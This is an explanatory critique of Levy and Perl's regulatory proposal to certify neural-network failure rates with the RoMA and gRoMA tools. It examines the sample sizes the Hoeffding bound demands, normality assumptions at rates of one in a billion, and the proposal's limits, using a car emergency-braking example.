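Levy and Perl want regulators to require a measured failure rate. They note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but doesn't specify how often they may fail. Under their proposal, an authority would first publish the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of input changes the system must withstand. The developer would then have to show that the system meets this standard. One clear advantage is that the public can dispute the acceptable rate separately from the measurement.

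The measurement uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these values follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would cross a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, averages the results and adds an allowance from Hoeffding's inequality. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights.

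RoMA measures how close wrong answers come to a threshold, which is something like a margin. But it uses these values to estimate a probability and doesn't apply a margin bound. It doesn't use VC dimension either.

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with a car's emergency braking system and adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide the permitted risk among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the required sample size in advance, but don't give the result. For an allowance of one in a billion with 99% confidence, the sample would need 2.3 billion billion photographs. Processing them at a million a second would take about 73,000 years. A plain test without any failures would need only 4.6 billion trials. The gap is so large because Hoeffding's inequality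 requires far more samples than necessary when failures are rare.

The units also differ, because the limit is per hour and the tools calculate a probability per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If failures were independent, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per image would mean a failure about every 9,000 hours.

Assuming a normal distribution is a bigger problem at such low rates. An event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, while a sample of a thousand copies rarely reaches beyond four. The copies can fit a normal distribution and still provide no evidence about the region where the failures are. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't correct for this, because it accounts only for the choice of photographs. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness,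 and that the certificate would then be false.

The reported estimates agree well with exact calculations on small networks and, in one test of random typing errors, were within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. The formal guarantee didn't hold in that test, because the values often weren't normally distributed. An error of 0.17 points is acceptable for a failure rate of several per cent, but it is 1.7 million times a rate of one in a billion.

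gRoMA also starts only from inputs that the network classifies correctly. If the braking system fails to recognise a pedestrian in a clear, unaltered photograph, that photograph doesn't count towards the certified rate. The certificate therefore limits how often random disturbances of the chosen kinds spoil a correct answer, and a developer would still need a test-set bound for the ordinary error rate.

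Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and unfamiliar inputs, and state that a material change in conditions immediately invalidates the certified rate. Their braking example gives no measured failure rate for any network. They describe it as a proof of concept and leave certifying a real system to future work.
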